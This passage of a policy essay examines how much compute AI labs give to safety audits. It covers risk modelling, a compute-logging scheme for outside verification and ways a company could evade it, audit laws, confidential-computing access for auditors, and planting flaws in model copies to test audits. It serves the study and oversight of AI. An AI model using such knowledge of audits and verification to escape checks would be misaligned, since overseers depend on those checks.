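The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 per cent of compute. Gan says that, according to Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that capability research would be the cheaper source there. The figure is suggestive, but not all of that spending goes to capability research. Gan's table of assumptions also lists the share for paying customers as "at most 27–38%". If it were 38 per cent, everything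 else would account for 62 per cent, just below the 64 per cent threshold.

In Gan's main case, taking the extra compute from customers and using more of it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the probability at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, it falls to 14 per cent. Also allowing cuts to capability research improves either result by less than one percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario, not as estimates.

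The cumulative risk, which is $-\ln(1-P)$ for a probability of catastrophe $P$, falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The size of the reduction depends mainly on how productive safety research is. Gan bases that productivity on another judgement by the AI Futures Project, which Gan interprets to mean that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. At that productivity, even the reference share of 5 per cent makes the monthly risk at the end of the 18 months nearly four-fifths lower than if nothing had been learned. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, taking compute from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers.

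Gan also finds that safety should get more compute relative to customers early on, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later risk. Under the main assumptions, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 per cent a month whenever the lab is free to adjust both. This argument for early spending applies to audit tools and methods, which a lab can develop before it needs them, but not to the audit of a particular model, which can begin only when the model exists and may be out of date after further training.

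### Can outsiders check the shares?

A promised share of compute means little if nobody can verify it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are large, expensive and countable, but it is difficult to establish what they were used for.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to measure how a company divides its compute between capability work and other work. The company would record every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and any AI agents that started the job or were started by it. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and use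 AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs into the two categories. Every two weeks or so, it would publish the totals with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them.

In their example of a company that is not slowing down, capability work takes 66 per cent of compute, including 2 per cent used to serve customers whose conversations later feed into training. Research without significant effects on capability takes 4 per cent of compute, or about 6 per cent of R&D compute, which is close to Anthropic's own figure. In their example of a company that is slowing down, capability work falls to 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

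Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents a company from hiding capability research under a safety label, but if applied strictly, it might also count some interpretability audits as capability work. For example, Anthropic used white-box tools to find the badly translated examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, which was useful for both safety and the product. If such an investigation counted as capability work, a lab with a safety quota would have a reason to prefer audits whose findings could not improve the model.

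The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. Such a sample catches large-scale mislabelling quite well. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other work really went to capability work, 30 independent draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96 per cent of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

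Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat. They worry most about attacks such as using compute outside the company's records and misclassifying capability work, and warn that both can happen without deliberate deception. They argue that further measures could keep the error around 6 per cent even under strong pressure. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the method could verify a fall in capability work from 66 to 20 per cent, but not a safety budget of 4 per cent or the part of it spent on interpretability audits.

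For a budget that small, an auditor would do better to inspect the audit itself. The lab could list the models, layers and transcripts it examined, and the auditor could rerun a random sample of the checks. The compute logs would still be useful for checking dates. Dean and Larsen discuss how similar records could be used to verify that a lab waited before using a new model for research. That would help outsiders check a window such as Anthropic's 14 days.

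### Why leave the amount to someone else?

A lab knows its models and tools better than any outsider, which is a good reason to let it choose its audit methods. That knowledge doesn't justify letting the lab decide alone how much auditing is enough, because the lab pays for the compute while other people would suffer much of the harm from a dangerous model.

In the earlier worked example, releasing a defective model caused a loss of 10,000 units, the best budget was 233 units, and the audit caught 78 per cent of defects. If the lab bears only a tenth of that loss and considers nothing else, its best budget falls to 8 units. At that budget, the lab never uses the slow method and catches only 10 per cent of defects. Labs have other motives, including their reputation and the convictions of their staff, but a rule should not depend on those.

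Commentators have made the same complaint about testing in general. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, objects that outside testers may be unable to verify a model's safety and that companies need not listen to them. It calls the result "a private company grading its own homework". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's case for starting with transparency laws and adding binding requirements later, because he also expected powerful AI within a year or two. Anthropic has since taken a stronger position, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer sufficient and that governments need to do more.

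### What the law requires

American rules are starting to require outside audits, but they specify little about what an audit must contain. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

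Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and at the recent pace, a lab could release several generations of models before then.

California and New York rely on disclosure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

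According to these accounts, none of the American rules sets an amount of compute for audits or requires a company to let auditors read a model's activations. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own published framework without looking inside a model. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer because companies that sign it commit to giving evaluation teams adequate compute and access. But the word "adequate" leaves the amount open, so a lab and its auditor may disagree about it.

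### Giving auditors access

Labs have a legitimate reason to limit access, since anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy the model. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the topics included confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs. In confidential computing, a protected part of a chip runs a program that neither side can secretly inspect or alter. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement about a computation is true without revealing the data behind it.

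MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of confidential computing involving AVERI, which works on independent AI audits, and using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The protected environment runs a test only after both sides have approved it and agreed who will receive the result. Confidentiality added less than 5 per cent to the compute, so it would hardly affect the size of an audit budget.

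More compute would not have fixed the pilot's other shortcomings, which came from engineering and trust. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the system, and the auditors could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also signed and checked the report that was meant to prove what had run, so an auditor still had to trust Google to some extent. AVERI knew about the remaining proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

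As a simpler solution, Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of compute that goes to safety. If their access includes activations and existing interpretability tools, they could carry out much deeper audits than the law requires. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw it, and evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it.

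The compute that outside auditors need depends mostly on whether they can use the lab's tools. With an existing NLA, producing 50 descriptions for each of 1,000 responses takes a few hours on one H100 chip. Training one large SAE from scratch would take about 46,000 chip-hours if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost nearly $140,000 for one layer, or about $14 million to train an SAE for each of a hundred layers. Few auditors could afford this, so a rule that grants access to a model but not to the lab's tools would limit most of them to simpler methods.

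An auditor who uses the lab's tools will miss what those tools miss, such as the difference between concepts that an SAE has merged. The auditor can measure this risk by planting flaws in copies of the model and counting how many the lab's audit finds without being told what they are. A contract or a law could reserve compute for such tests and give the auditor control over it.
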